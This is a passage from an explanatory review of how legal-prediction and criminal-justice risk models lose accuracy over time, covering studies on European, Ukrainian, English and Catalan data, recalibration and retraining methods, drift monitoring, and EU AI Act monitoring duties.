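Classifiers are often tested on Chinese criminal judgments. *JPO* (2026) introduces a new collection of these because widely used ones such as CAIL2018 contain older judgments and may not reflect recent cases and wording. This is a reason to expect lower scores on recent cases, but it doesn't show how much lower. The main Swiss collection, *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (2021), contains Federal Supreme Court decisions from 2000 to 2020. Santosh and colleagues list it among the studies that split training and test cases by date,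 but a later Ukrainian study describes the split as random. Even a single split by date would give only the score on later cases, with nothing to compare it to.

### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights is not a criminal court, but it hears many complaints about criminal trials under Article 6 of the European Convention, the right to a fair trial. In *Taking the Law More Seriously by Investigating Design Choices in Machine Learning*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij predicted from the facts of each Article 6 case whether the court had found a violation. For each test year, they trained one model only on earlier cases and another on the same number of cases drawn at random from before and after that year.

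They also trained models on different numbers of past years and tested them on cases from 2013 to 2022. They measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 100 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that guesses or always gives the same answer.

| Model | Random years, tested on 2000–2022 | Past years only, tested on 2000–2022 | Last 5 years, tested on 2013–2022 | Last 35 years, tested on 2013–2022 |
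|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 35.3 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 39.6 |
| Naive Bayes | 29.4 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.4 |
| Random forest | 33.4 | 30.2 | 36.6 | 35.4 |
| BERT (neural network) | 26.7 | 26.3 | 33.3 | 34.3 |

Training only on past cases lowered the random forest's score by about 3 points and had almost no effect on the others, except that naive Bayes improved. The length of the training window also made little difference. Steging and colleagues infer that the court's reading of Article 6 stayed stable enough for prediction. The drop was much larger (14 points for BERT) when they included test years back to 1979, but the early years have very few cases to train on.

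Most of the court's judgments are recent, so a longer window adds relatively few cases, which makes the window result less surprising. The court also publishes its account of the facts after the judgment, as Steging and colleagues note, so the text may contain hints of the outcome. If those hints are similar in every decade, they would make all the models seem more stable than they would be on cases still awaiting judgment.

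Santosh and colleagues found a clearer effect of age when they trained models on either the older or the newer half of the court's cases up to 2016 and tested them on cases from 2017 to 2019. The models predicted which articles of the Convention a state had violated or which ones the applicant had invoked. Training on the newer half gave scores of 52.3 for violations and 49.1 for the applicants' claims, compared with 47.7 and 43.8 for the older half. Training on both halves did best, with 53.3 and 51.9. Old cases therefore seem to help when added to recent ones but to be a poor replacement for them, which fits the results for Article 6.

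The words in the judgments changed too. Santosh and colleagues compared the vocabulary of each half with that of the test cases. The older half differed more, even among cases with the same label, which a base-rate shift alone can't explain.

### Ukrainian courts before and during the war

The most detailed period-by-period measurement is in *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Ovcharov, 2026), which used about 428,000 Ukrainian court decisions from three periods: 2008 to 2013, before the war; 2014 to 2021, after Russia annexed Crimea; and 2022 to 2026, after the full-scale invasion. The decisions are all civil or commercial, not criminal. The models read the facts of a case and predict whether the court granted the claim, granted it in part or dismissed it.

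Ovcharov trained models on the earliest 80% of decisions in each period, then tested every model on the latest 10% of decisions from each of the three periods. There were four neural networks: a smaller and a larger general language model, and two more, also one smaller and one larger, that were first trained on a huge collection of legal texts in many languages.

He reports macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each outcome, where F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). If the three outcomes are equally common, a model that always predicts "granted" has an F1 of 50% for that outcome and zero for the others, so its macro-F1 is 17%. If 84% of claims were granted, the same model would have an accuracy of 84% but a macro-F1 of 30%.

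Models trained on 2008 to 2013 lost between 11 and 27 points when they moved from their own period to the latest one. A model trained on the latest period serves as the reference and splits each loss into harder cases and a stale model:

| Model | 2008–13 model on its own period | 2008–13 model on 2022–26 | 2022–26 model on 2022–26 | Loss from harder cases | Loss from staleness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
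| General, smaller | 67.2 | 46.9 | 60.3 | 6.9 | 13.4 |
| General, larger | 68.2 | 41.0 | 59.1 | 9.1 | 18.1 |
| Legal, smaller | 49.1 | 37.9 | 56.3 | −7.2 | 18.4 |
| Legal, larger | 54.2 | 42.0 | 56.2 | −2.0 | 14.2 |

For the smaller general model, about a third of the 20-point loss comes from harder cases, and retraining would not recover it. The legal models lost only 11 and 12 points in total, but they were as stale as the general ones. Their total loss is smaller only because they did badly on their own period, where the smaller legal model's score varied by about 8 points between training runs. The smaller loss therefore doesn't support Ovcharov's conclusion that legal pretraining makes models less sensitive to time.

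The way the data were sampled limits how far these results apply to a working court. Ovcharov artificially balanced the outcomes in the two later periods, with 50,000 decisions each. The earliest period has about 50,000 granted, 50,000 partly granted and 28,000 dismissed. He calls this the natural mix, but he may have capped the first two groups, since their counts are equal and round. Balancing removes any real change in how often claims succeed, so the study can't detect one. The smaller share of dismissals in the early training data could also explain why the score on dismissals fell most, by 22 points. It can't explain most of the drop on later cases, though, because the smaller general model trained on the balanced middle period scored only 48.4 on the latest cases.

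The labels come from a program that searches the ruling for key phrases. Ovcharov's earlier paper, *Tokenizer Fertility and Zero-Shot Performance of Foundation Models on Ukrainian Legal Text* (2026), found that about 9% of such labels were wrong in a sample of 300 decisions. If the program makes more mistakes on wartime wording, the latest cases will look harder than they are. Accuracy on the latest period also fell for two large language models that Ovcharov had not trained on any of the periods, from 90.5% to 61.3% and from 88.1% to 66.1%. Either harder cases or worse labels could explain these drops.

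A separate published list of each model's results on its own period differs from the figures above by up to 3 points, so differences smaller than that mean little.

### A word-count model and the neural networks

Ovcharov also reports results for a much simpler model, a logistic regression on counts of words and two-word phrases, with rarer ones given more weight. It scored 86.5, 83.7 and 69.3 within the three periods, 10 to 19 points above the best neural network each time. He suggests that the neural networks do worse because they read only the first 512 tokens (words or word fragments) of each text, while the simple model reads all of it.

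The simple model's scores can't be compared directly with the neural scores, because they come from the earlier paper and are accuracies on the natural mix of outcomes, while the neural scores are macro-F1 on mostly balanced data. Among the 273 decisions whose labels Ovcharov checked in that paper, 84% were "granted", so if the simple model's test data had a similar mix, always answering "granted" would score nearly as well as the model did before the war. He also says that the simple model can pick up explicit outcome phrases, so it may have relied on text that states the outcome. The sample is unclear, because he describes drawing 6,000 decisions per period from a dataset that has only 2,610 from before the war.

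The simple model also lost 27.9 points, falling from 86.5 in the first period to 58.6 in the last. The version trained on the last period scored 69.3 there, so 17.2 points of the loss came from harder cases and 10.7 from outdated training data.

### Does legal language accumulate?

Ovcharov attributes his results to legal language being additive, meaning that new laws add terms and procedures but rarely remove old ones. The training text of a model trained on recent decisions therefore includes most of the older language, while a model trained on old decisions gets no examples of the new language. His main evidence is that the smaller general model trained on 2022 to 2026 scored 69.3 on pre-war cases, 9 points better than on its own period, while the pre-war model lost 20 points when tested on 2022 to 2026 cases.

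Most of that 9-point gain arose because the pre-war cases were easier. A fairer comparison scores the old and new models on the same cases. On pre-war cases, the new model scored 69.3 and the pre-war model 67.2. For the larger general model, the scores were 68.6 and 68.2. By this measure, the neural networks lost nothing when tested on earlier cases but lost 13 to 18 points when tested on later ones. That asymmetry is about half as large as the 29 and 37 points Ovcharov reports for the two general models.

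For the word-count model, the advantage of testing on older rather than newer cases nearly disappears when models are compared on the same test cases. Trained on the latest period, it scored 79.5 on pre-war cases, 7 points below the model trained on pre-war cases. It lost 10.7 points when trained on older cases and tested on newer ones. Ovcharov reports that transfer to older periods beat transfer to newer ones by 14.6 points on average, but comparing models on the same test cases reduces this to about 3 points, which could be chance with 1,000 test decisions per period. If newer decisions contained all of the older language, the advantage should have been clearest in a model that counts words.

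Ovcharov also says that a pre-war model was never trained on charges of collaboration. This can't explain the performance losses on the 428,000 decisions, which include no criminal charges. Procedural changes under martial law and new kinds of civil claim remain possible causes. A change in how courts open their decisions could also be a cause, because the neural networks often process only the opening. The study can't establish whether judges began to decide the same facts differently or received different cases.

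In one experiment, training a model first on Swiss judgments and then on pre-war Ukrainian ones improved its scores in every period, but the drop from the first period to the last stayed at about 21 points. Ovcharov concludes that the loss over time does not depend on the jurisdiction. The evidence for this is thin, because the later test cases all came from Ukraine and the Swiss training did cut the drop from the first period to the middle one from 12 points to 6.

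### Training in date order

Ovcharov trained the general models on the three periods in order, so the newest cases influenced their weights last. The smaller model then scored about 59.7 on the latest cases and the larger one 60.6, compared with 60.3 and 59.1 for models trained on the latest period alone. The older data didn't clearly improve predictions for new cases, but it kept the models accurate on old ones, with scores of about 71 and 72 on pre-war cases. Training in reverse order lowered scores on the latest cases by 12 to 14 points. Each figure rests on only one or two runs, and Ovcharov doesn't report a model trained on all the periods shuffled together.

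Santosh and colleagues compared ordinary training on shuffled data with training in date order on six classification tasks. Four of the tasks concern the topics of British and European Union legislation, and two concern the European Court of Human Rights. The study also tested date order combined with methods that stop a model from forgetting older examples. One of these, replay, mixes a sample of old examples into each new round of training. Another, LoRA, freezes the original language model and trains only small added sets of weights. The table gives the average macro-F1 over repeated cut-off dates.

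| Task | Shuffled | Date order | Date order with replay | Date order with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British laws, 18 topics | 79.0 | 80.0 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| British laws, 69 topics | 55.6 | 56.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 |
| EU laws, 21 topics | 64.7 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 65.6 |
| EU laws, 127 topics | 35.6 | 34.6 | 39.6 | 40.4 |
| Human rights court, articles violated | 51.4 | 49.9 | 51.8 | 52.5 |
| Human rights court, articles invoked | 47.2 | 46.7 | 47.5 | 47.1 |

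Training in date order alone helped with the British laws but hurt in the other four tasks. Santosh and colleagues attribute the losses to overfitting to recent data. Adding replay or LoRA helped by up to 5 points on legislation but by about 1 point or less on court cases. Santosh and colleagues report that every method of this kind beat shuffled training on every measure, but LoRA scored slightly lower than shuffled training on articles invoked. The scores vary by about 4 to 9 points around their averages, so the gains for court cases may not be real.

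The opposite approach is to train a model to ignore whatever is specific to one period. This gave a lower macro-F1 than shuffled training in all six tasks. In predicting which articles were violated, however, one such method raised micro-F1 from 69.3 to 76.3. Micro-F1 counts every label equally and so depends mostly on the common articles. Ignoring the period apparently helped with the articles most often found violated and hurt with the rare ones.

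## Can recalibration or retraining repair an ageing model?

When Ovcharov retrained the neural networks on recent Ukrainian decisions, they scored 13 to 18 points higher on those decisions than the pre-war models had. Retraining takes a lot of resources, though, and some ageing models need much less. An agency can shift a model's intercept, rescale its slope, refit it on recent cases or redesign its features.

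### From the smallest repair to the largest

An intercept shift is the odds correction described earlier, which fully repairs a pure base-rate shift. It requires only the scores of recent cases and the number that had the outcome.

The next step up rescales the forecasts as well:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Here a is the intercept shift and b is the slope. A slope below 1 pulls the forecasts closer together, and a slope above 1 spreads them out. Suppose a tool forecasts a 60% risk for suspects with a conviction and 20% for an equal number without one, but the true risks later move to 50% and 30%. The average forecast and the actual rate are both still 40%, so recalibrating the intercept alone would change nothing. Setting b = 0.47 and a = −0.19 corrects the forecasts to 50% and 30%. To estimate a and b, the agency needs to know which people reoffended, as well as how many.

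Neither repair changes the order of the cases, as long as b is positive. If youth stops being a sign of risk but a previous conviction remains one, the agency has to refit the model to give each feature a new weight.

| Repair | What it can fix | New data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Shift the intercept | A base-rate shift | Recent scores and the overall outcome rate |
| Rescale the slope too | A concept shift that weakens or strengthens all features by the same proportion | Individual outcomes, often for a few hundred people |
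| Refit on recent cases | A concept shift that affects features differently | Individual outcomes, often for thousands of people |
| Redesign the features | New forms, counting rules or laws | Old cases recoded to match the new ones, plus the outcomes needed for refitting |

If only the mix of cases has changed, the model needs no repair as long as it was accurate for every type of case. If it was inaccurate for a type that has become common, the agency can refit it by giving more weight to the old cases that most resemble the new ones. This uses only the new cases' features, so the agency doesn't have to wait for their outcomes.

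Zhou and colleagues describe an example of redesigned features from earlier work by Nestor and others. An intensive care unit changed its records system in 2008, after which predictions of death suddenly got worse. Nestor's team largely reversed the decline by grouping the raw codes into clinical concepts that existed in both systems and training on the full history. A police force that replaces its weapons list could similarly define "blade" using both the old and new codes. It can't do this for a detail that nobody used to record, or for an offence that didn't previously exist.

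### An update to a Swedish tool in England

The Oxford Risk of Recidivism tool (OxRec) estimates the risk of violent reoffending after prison from 14 facts, such as age, previous violence and drug problems. Its developers built it with data on 37,100 people released from Swedish prisons. Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, tested it on 1,770 people who left prison for the Thames Valley police area between April 2017 and March 2018.

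They followed a protocol with three steps, moving to the next only if the model still performed poorly. The first step tests the model unchanged. The second updates the baseline risk and multiplies the score by a constant, much like the intercept and slope above. The third re-estimates the weights of individual features.

At the first step, the model ranked people reasonably well, but its forecasts were far too low. In the group, 31% had reoffended violently within one year and 43% within two years, compared with 12% and 21% in Sweden. Beaudry and colleagues put the ratio of actual to predicted offences at about 1.7, which implies an average two-year forecast of about 25%. They also write that the actual risk was two to three times the prediction, which is hard to reconcile with that ratio unless the higher figure applies only to some groups.

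The second step brought the average forecast close to the observed reoffending rate. Beaudry and colleagues skipped the third step because the features had similar effects in both countries. The AUC for two-year reoffending was 0.71. The updated forecasts were still slightly too high for the people at lowest risk and slightly too low for those at highest risk.

The update matters to anyone who acts on a fixed cut-off. At a cut-off of 40%, the updated tool identified 77% of the people who reoffended within two years and flagged about 59% of the whole group. Someone with an updated forecast of 40% would have had a forecast of roughly 23% under the original Swedish version, so an official who applied the 40% cut-off to the original forecasts would have missed many of these reoffenders.

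These results provide little evidence about ageing alone, because the Swedish and English data differed in many other ways. The Swedish outcome was a conviction, while the English one also included people whom the police only suspected. The English records had no data on education or income, so everyone received the Swedish average for those features. Police warnings about mental health and drugs replaced diagnoses. Beaudry and colleagues also updated the model and tested it on the same 1,770 people, so the average forecast was almost guaranteed to match the observed rate. A test on people released a year later would show whether the repair lasts.

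In Chicago, where several coefficients changed between generations, the same stepwise check would probably have gone on to the third step. But the check can miss a changed coefficient in a small sample, so stopping at the second step is safer with thousands of outcomes than with hundreds.

### Recalibrating and retraining side by side

None of the criminal justice studies compares the repairs over many years. Rahman and Tabassum (2026) did so for lending in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, using 1.35 million loans issued between June 2007 and December 2018, about 20% of which defaulted. They trained boosted trees on the loans issued before 2010, then tested four ways of maintaining the model on each year's new loans.

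| Maintenance, 2010–2018 | Average AUC | Average calibration error | Updates in nine years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.608 | 0.035 | None |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 9 recalibrations |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 9 retrainings |
| Update only when the data drift | 0.641 | 0.032 | 1 retraining, 2 recalibrations |

The calibration error is the average gap between the forecast and the actual rate among loans with similar forecasts. Recalibration reduced this error about as much as retraining did, but had almost no effect on the AUC. Retraining once (last row) achieved about three fifths of the AUC gain from retraining every year.

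The last row is probably too favourable. Rahman and Tabassum chose the settings that trigger an update by trying 69 combinations on the same nine years, which a lender in 2010 could not have done. Some of the gain from retraining may also come from having more loans to learn from, because the first model was trained on only two and a half years of lending.

Results also varied more from year to year with yearly recalibration than when the model was left alone. Rahman and Tabassum attributed this to their recalibration method, which can fit any rising curve between scores and outcomes and, they said, overreacted to noise in a single year. With only nine years to compare, the difference could be chance, but an agency with few cases has good reason to prefer the two-number version, which is less likely to fit noise.

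Their method also assumes that one year's outcomes are known in time to update the model for the next. This assumption can fail for loans, because borrowers may default years after taking one out, and it is false for most criminal justice labels. With a five-year label such as RisCanvi's, the newest usable cases are five years old when the model is repaired. If the next repair came five years later, those cases would be at least ten years old by then. Recalibration also has to wait for outcomes, although it needs fewer of them than retraining.

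A shorter follow-up allows earlier but rougher recalibration. In the English OxRec sample, 550 of the 765 people who reoffended within two years did so in the first year. An agency could therefore recalibrate a two-year forecast on one-year outcomes by assuming that this share stays at 72%. The assumption is risky when the label depends on a court decision, because slower trials lower the one-year rate even if behaviour stays the same.

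### How much old data to keep

Training on more cases makes a model's weights less noisy, but old cases pull the weights towards relationships that may no longer hold. Yao and colleagues tested this trade-off in their student-records study, first with simulated data and then with real data.

When nothing changed over time, adding older data helped a little at first and then made no difference. Older data lowered the AUC under concept shift, but by less when the features drifted too. In another simulation, only one of two groups went through a concept shift. Adding older data improved the model for the stable group but made it worse for the other, whose older cases no longer matched its current pattern. A police force that trains a model on 15 years of data may therefore get worse predictions for younger suspects if only their group has changed, even as predictions for older suspects improve.

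The real data covered 1.3 million students who entered 23 American community colleges between 2010 and 2021, and the task was to predict whether a student would return for a second year. For each college, Yao and colleagues trained on periods that started in different years but all ended in 2020, then tested on the 2021 entrants. At some colleges the length of the training period hardly affected the AUC, at others longer periods raised it modestly and steadily, and at the rest it rose and then fell as the researchers added older years.

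Across all the colleges together, the amount of shift had no significant link with the AUC. But among the third of training sets with the most students, the AUC was linked to concept shift. A large training set already has little noise, so adding outdated cases helps less and can do more harm. All the tests used 2021, when colleges were still recovering from the pandemic, and a different amount of past data might have worked better in an ordinary year.

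The medical study by Zhou and colleagues allows a wider comparison. Its four-period window did badly on lung cancer data and well on national COVID-19 data. A period is a month for COVID-19 and a year for everything else.

| Data | Cases | Models trained on the recent window, compared with the full history |
|---|---|---|
| Breast and lung cancer | About 460,000 each | Similar at first, worse when 8 to 22 years old |
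| Colon cancer | 254,000 | Little difference |
| COVID-19, national | 941,000 | Better at every age |
| COVID-19, one region | 35,000 | Worse |
| Intensive care | 53,000 | Equal or slightly better when new, worse later |
| Liver transplant candidates | 144,000 | Equal or slightly better when new, worse later |
| Chest X-rays | 376,000 | Equal or slightly better when new, worse later |

In the last four rows, the full history's advantage disappeared when Zhou and colleagues cut the history to the size of the window, so the advantage came from having more cases. The window did better only on the national COVID-19 data, which had the most cases and few features and covered a fast-changing disease.

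A prison service like Catalonia's, with fewer than 18,000 releases in ten years and 43 features, should probably keep all its history unless it knows of a break in the records. A large police force with hundreds of thousands of arrests and a simple model can more safely drop old years. These are guesses based on studies of students and patients, but an agency can check them on its own archive by comparing training windows at several past cut-off dates.

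Montana and colleagues suggest a compromise, which is to keep all the cases but give older ones less weight, with the weight shrinking exponentially. They did not test it. One version halves a case's weight every h years:

weight = 0.5^(age / h)

With a half-life of three years (h = 3), a case from three years ago counts half as much as a new one, and a case from six years ago counts a quarter as much. Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases a year for ten years. The weighted cases are on average 2.7 years older than the newest, the same as if the agency used only the most recent 6.5 years or so and weighted every case equally. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the weighted cases provide about as much information as 7,100 equally weighted cases, compared with 6,500 in the shorter window.

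Weighting recent cases more heavily brings only a small gain, so it would be worth the trouble mainly when conditions change gradually. If they change on a known date, as with a new counting rule or statute, dropping earlier cases makes more sense than gradually reducing their weight. Either way, the agency has to choose h or the length of the window, and an unsuitable choice can do as much harm as an outdated model.

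Montana and colleagues also propose adding features that describe conditions affecting a whole generation, such as a city's arrest rate. However, everyone in a city shares the same value in a given year, so ten years of data from one city contain only ten values of the feature, no matter how many people the data cover. A model can easily mistake a coincidence in those ten years for a lasting pattern.

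### Early and late warnings

An agency can see some signs of trouble on the day a case arrives, and others only after years.

The earliest sign that a model is ageing is a change in its features. For numerical features, a common measure of this change is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. It is the largest gap, across all possible values, between the share of old cases at or below a value and the share of new cases at or below it. If 30% of suspects used to have at most one previous arrest and 45% do now, the statistic is at least 0.15. For yes/no features, the analyst can compare the share of yeses in old and new cases.

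These measures can raise a false alarm. In the simulation by Yao and colleagues, the measure of feature drift rose as the researchers went further back in time, while the AUC stayed flat. In the real data, the measure rose steadily at every college, but accuracy fell at only some of them. The measures can also miss the worst changes, such as the earlier example in which two groups of suspects swap risks while every feature keeps its old distribution.

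The drift-triggered method in the lending study averages the drift of all ten features and does nothing when the average is low, even if the calibration error is high. The average can also be low when one feature has drifted a lot and the others are stable. Monitoring each feature separately, and focusing on the ones with the largest weights, avoids this second problem.

Counts of missing values are also available immediately, and they are the easiest check to run. If the number of blank conviction fields jumps in the month a new computer system starts, the system is probably the cause. If the database stores blanks as "no", the problem will show up as a sudden fall in the share of "yes" entries.

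Outcomes are the only direct evidence of concept shift, and they arrive last. An agency needs known outcomes for about 750 people to have a good chance of noticing that a group with a 40% forecast has a real rate of 35%. Catalonia released 1,881 people in 2019, so about five months of releases would be enough, but the outcomes would take another five years. Singh and Castillo count only 655 releases of women in the ten years to 2019. At that rate, reaching 750 women would take more than 11 years, plus the five-year wait, so a tool could be badly out of date for women long before an agency had enough outcomes to detect it.

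According to Singh and Castillo, most people who reoffend after leaving a Catalan prison do so within the first year, so a count of new offences at six or twelve months would give some warning that a model is ageing. The count can mislead if the police become faster or slower at recording and solving crimes, and it leaves out anyone a judge has kept in custody.

### Tools that change their own data

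When officials act on a tool's predictions, they affect the outcomes that later enter its training data. The direction of the resulting error depends on what the officials do.

Suppose a bail tool flags 200 defendants who each have a 50% chance of a new arrest if released, and the court detains 150 of them. If the database records the detained defendants as having no new arrest, it shows 25 arrests among 200 people, or 12.5%. A model trained on these records would rate similar defendants as low-risk. Leaving out the detained defendants helps, but in practice the court may have released the safest 50. If their true risk was 30%, the new model would still underestimate the risk of the rest.

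Supporting high-risk people creates a similar error. Beaudry and colleagues suggest that prisons could use OxRec to prioritise high-risk people for help on release, such as contact with mental health services. If this help lowers the risk of everyone with a 40% forecast to 30%, the forecast will look ten percentage points too high. Recalibrating it to 30% may move these people below the threshold for help. They would then lose the support, and their risk would return to 40%.

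Extra policing has the opposite effect, making people with high scores look riskier. For example, two men each commit three offences during the follow-up period. The first has a 10% chance of arrest for each offence, so his chance of being arrested at least once is 27%. The second has a high score, so officers watch him more closely and his chance of arrest for each offence rises to 20%. His chance of at least one arrest is then 49%. A model trained on these arrests learns that the second man's features carry nearly twice the risk, though the two men behaved identically. Singh and Castillo cite this kind of feedback as a reason to avoid labels based on arrests, especially because police arrest some groups more often than others. A label based on prison sentences reduces the feedback but doesn't remove it, since most sentences begin with an arrest.

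Retraining on newer data makes all three problems worse, because a larger share of the cases comes from the period when the tool was in use. To separate the tool's errors from its effects, an agency has to record each person's score at the time of the decision and what officials did in response, but few archives built for casework hold both.

### Updates and withdrawals in practice

Montana and colleagues write that agencies commonly leave risk tools unchanged for ten years or more, and sometimes for over 15. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency developed its tool for predicting missed court dates in 2003 and used it without an update until 2020. The English reconviction scale's forecasts were still about right on average after 16 years, so an old tool isn't necessarily wrong. But an agency can't know whether its own tool has held up as well unless it checks.

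Thompson reports that Durham Constabulary stopped using HART in 2020, citing the resources needed to keep refining and refreshing the model to satisfy ethical and legal oversight. HART had also proved only slightly more accurate than the custody officers it was meant to help. Among people who came into custody between September 2016 and October 2017, its forecasts were right 53.8% of the time and the officers' 52.2%.

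HART was right 62.8% of the time in the 2013 test, so its accuracy had fallen. But the two samples may differ in more than their dates, and Durham's rehabilitation programme could have changed some of the later outcomes. Thompson also reports that HART rated 89.8% of those in the later sample who returned for a serious offence as high-risk, compared with 52.7% in the 2013 test. If both figures measure the same thing, HART must have been rating many more people as high-risk by 2016, which would help to explain the fall in overall accuracy.

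In Catalonia, a shortage of labels limits retraining. Staff decide whether each released prisoner counts as a reoffender by applying complicated legal rules, and the authorities lack the resources to do this regularly. Singh and Castillo's data set has about 17 times as many releases as the current version of RisCanvi was trained on, which implies that RisCanvi's training set had roughly 1,000. They turned the legal rules into a program and had researchers at the Department of Justice correct samples of its output until the program and the researchers agreed completely. The program then reproduced the official labels for all releases from 2010 to 2015. It can clear the backlog of unlabelled releases, but it still takes five years after a release to know whether the person reoffended in that period.

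The models they trained on the larger data set did much better than RisCanvi on the 2019 releases. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders classified correctly, was about 70%, compared with 55% for RisCanvi. RisCanvi's figure for the 2010–2014 releases was only 56%, so the gap is not evidence that it had aged. The new models had far more training data and a method that weighted both kinds of error equally, and the one-sided training data described earlier also made them more likely to flag people. RisCanvi missed most reoffenders but wrongly flagged few non-reoffenders, so a lower cut-off on its existing scores might have closed some of the gap without retraining.

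### What European law will require

Of these three places, only Catalonia is subject to EU law. The EU's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) classifies systems that assess the risk of reoffending as high-risk. Article 17 requires the provider, the body that develops a system or has it developed, to run a documented quality management system with procedures for testing the AI system, managing its data and handling changes to it.

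Once a high-risk system is in use, its provider must collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, according to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*. The provider must use the data to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Neither article sets an interval for updates or a limit on how far accuracy may fall before a provider has to retrain.

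The main duties are not yet in force for these tools. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law that took effect in July, postponed them because technical standards and national supervision were behind schedule. Under the amended *Article 113*, the high-risk rules, including Article 17, apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027. The National Law Review lists law enforcement among the areas affected by the 16-month delay. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published one of the missing standards, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

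Article 72 is in a different chapter, which has applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns whether high-risk systems comply with requirements that don't apply to reoffending tools until December 2027, so it probably has little practical effect on those tools before then. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan.

Article 72 also exempts the sensitive operational data of law enforcement authorities. A company that sells a risk tool to a police force has to monitor how well the tool works, but the force may withhold the records that contain the outcomes. Without those records, the company could still track changes in any features and scores it receives, but it could not measure a concept shift.
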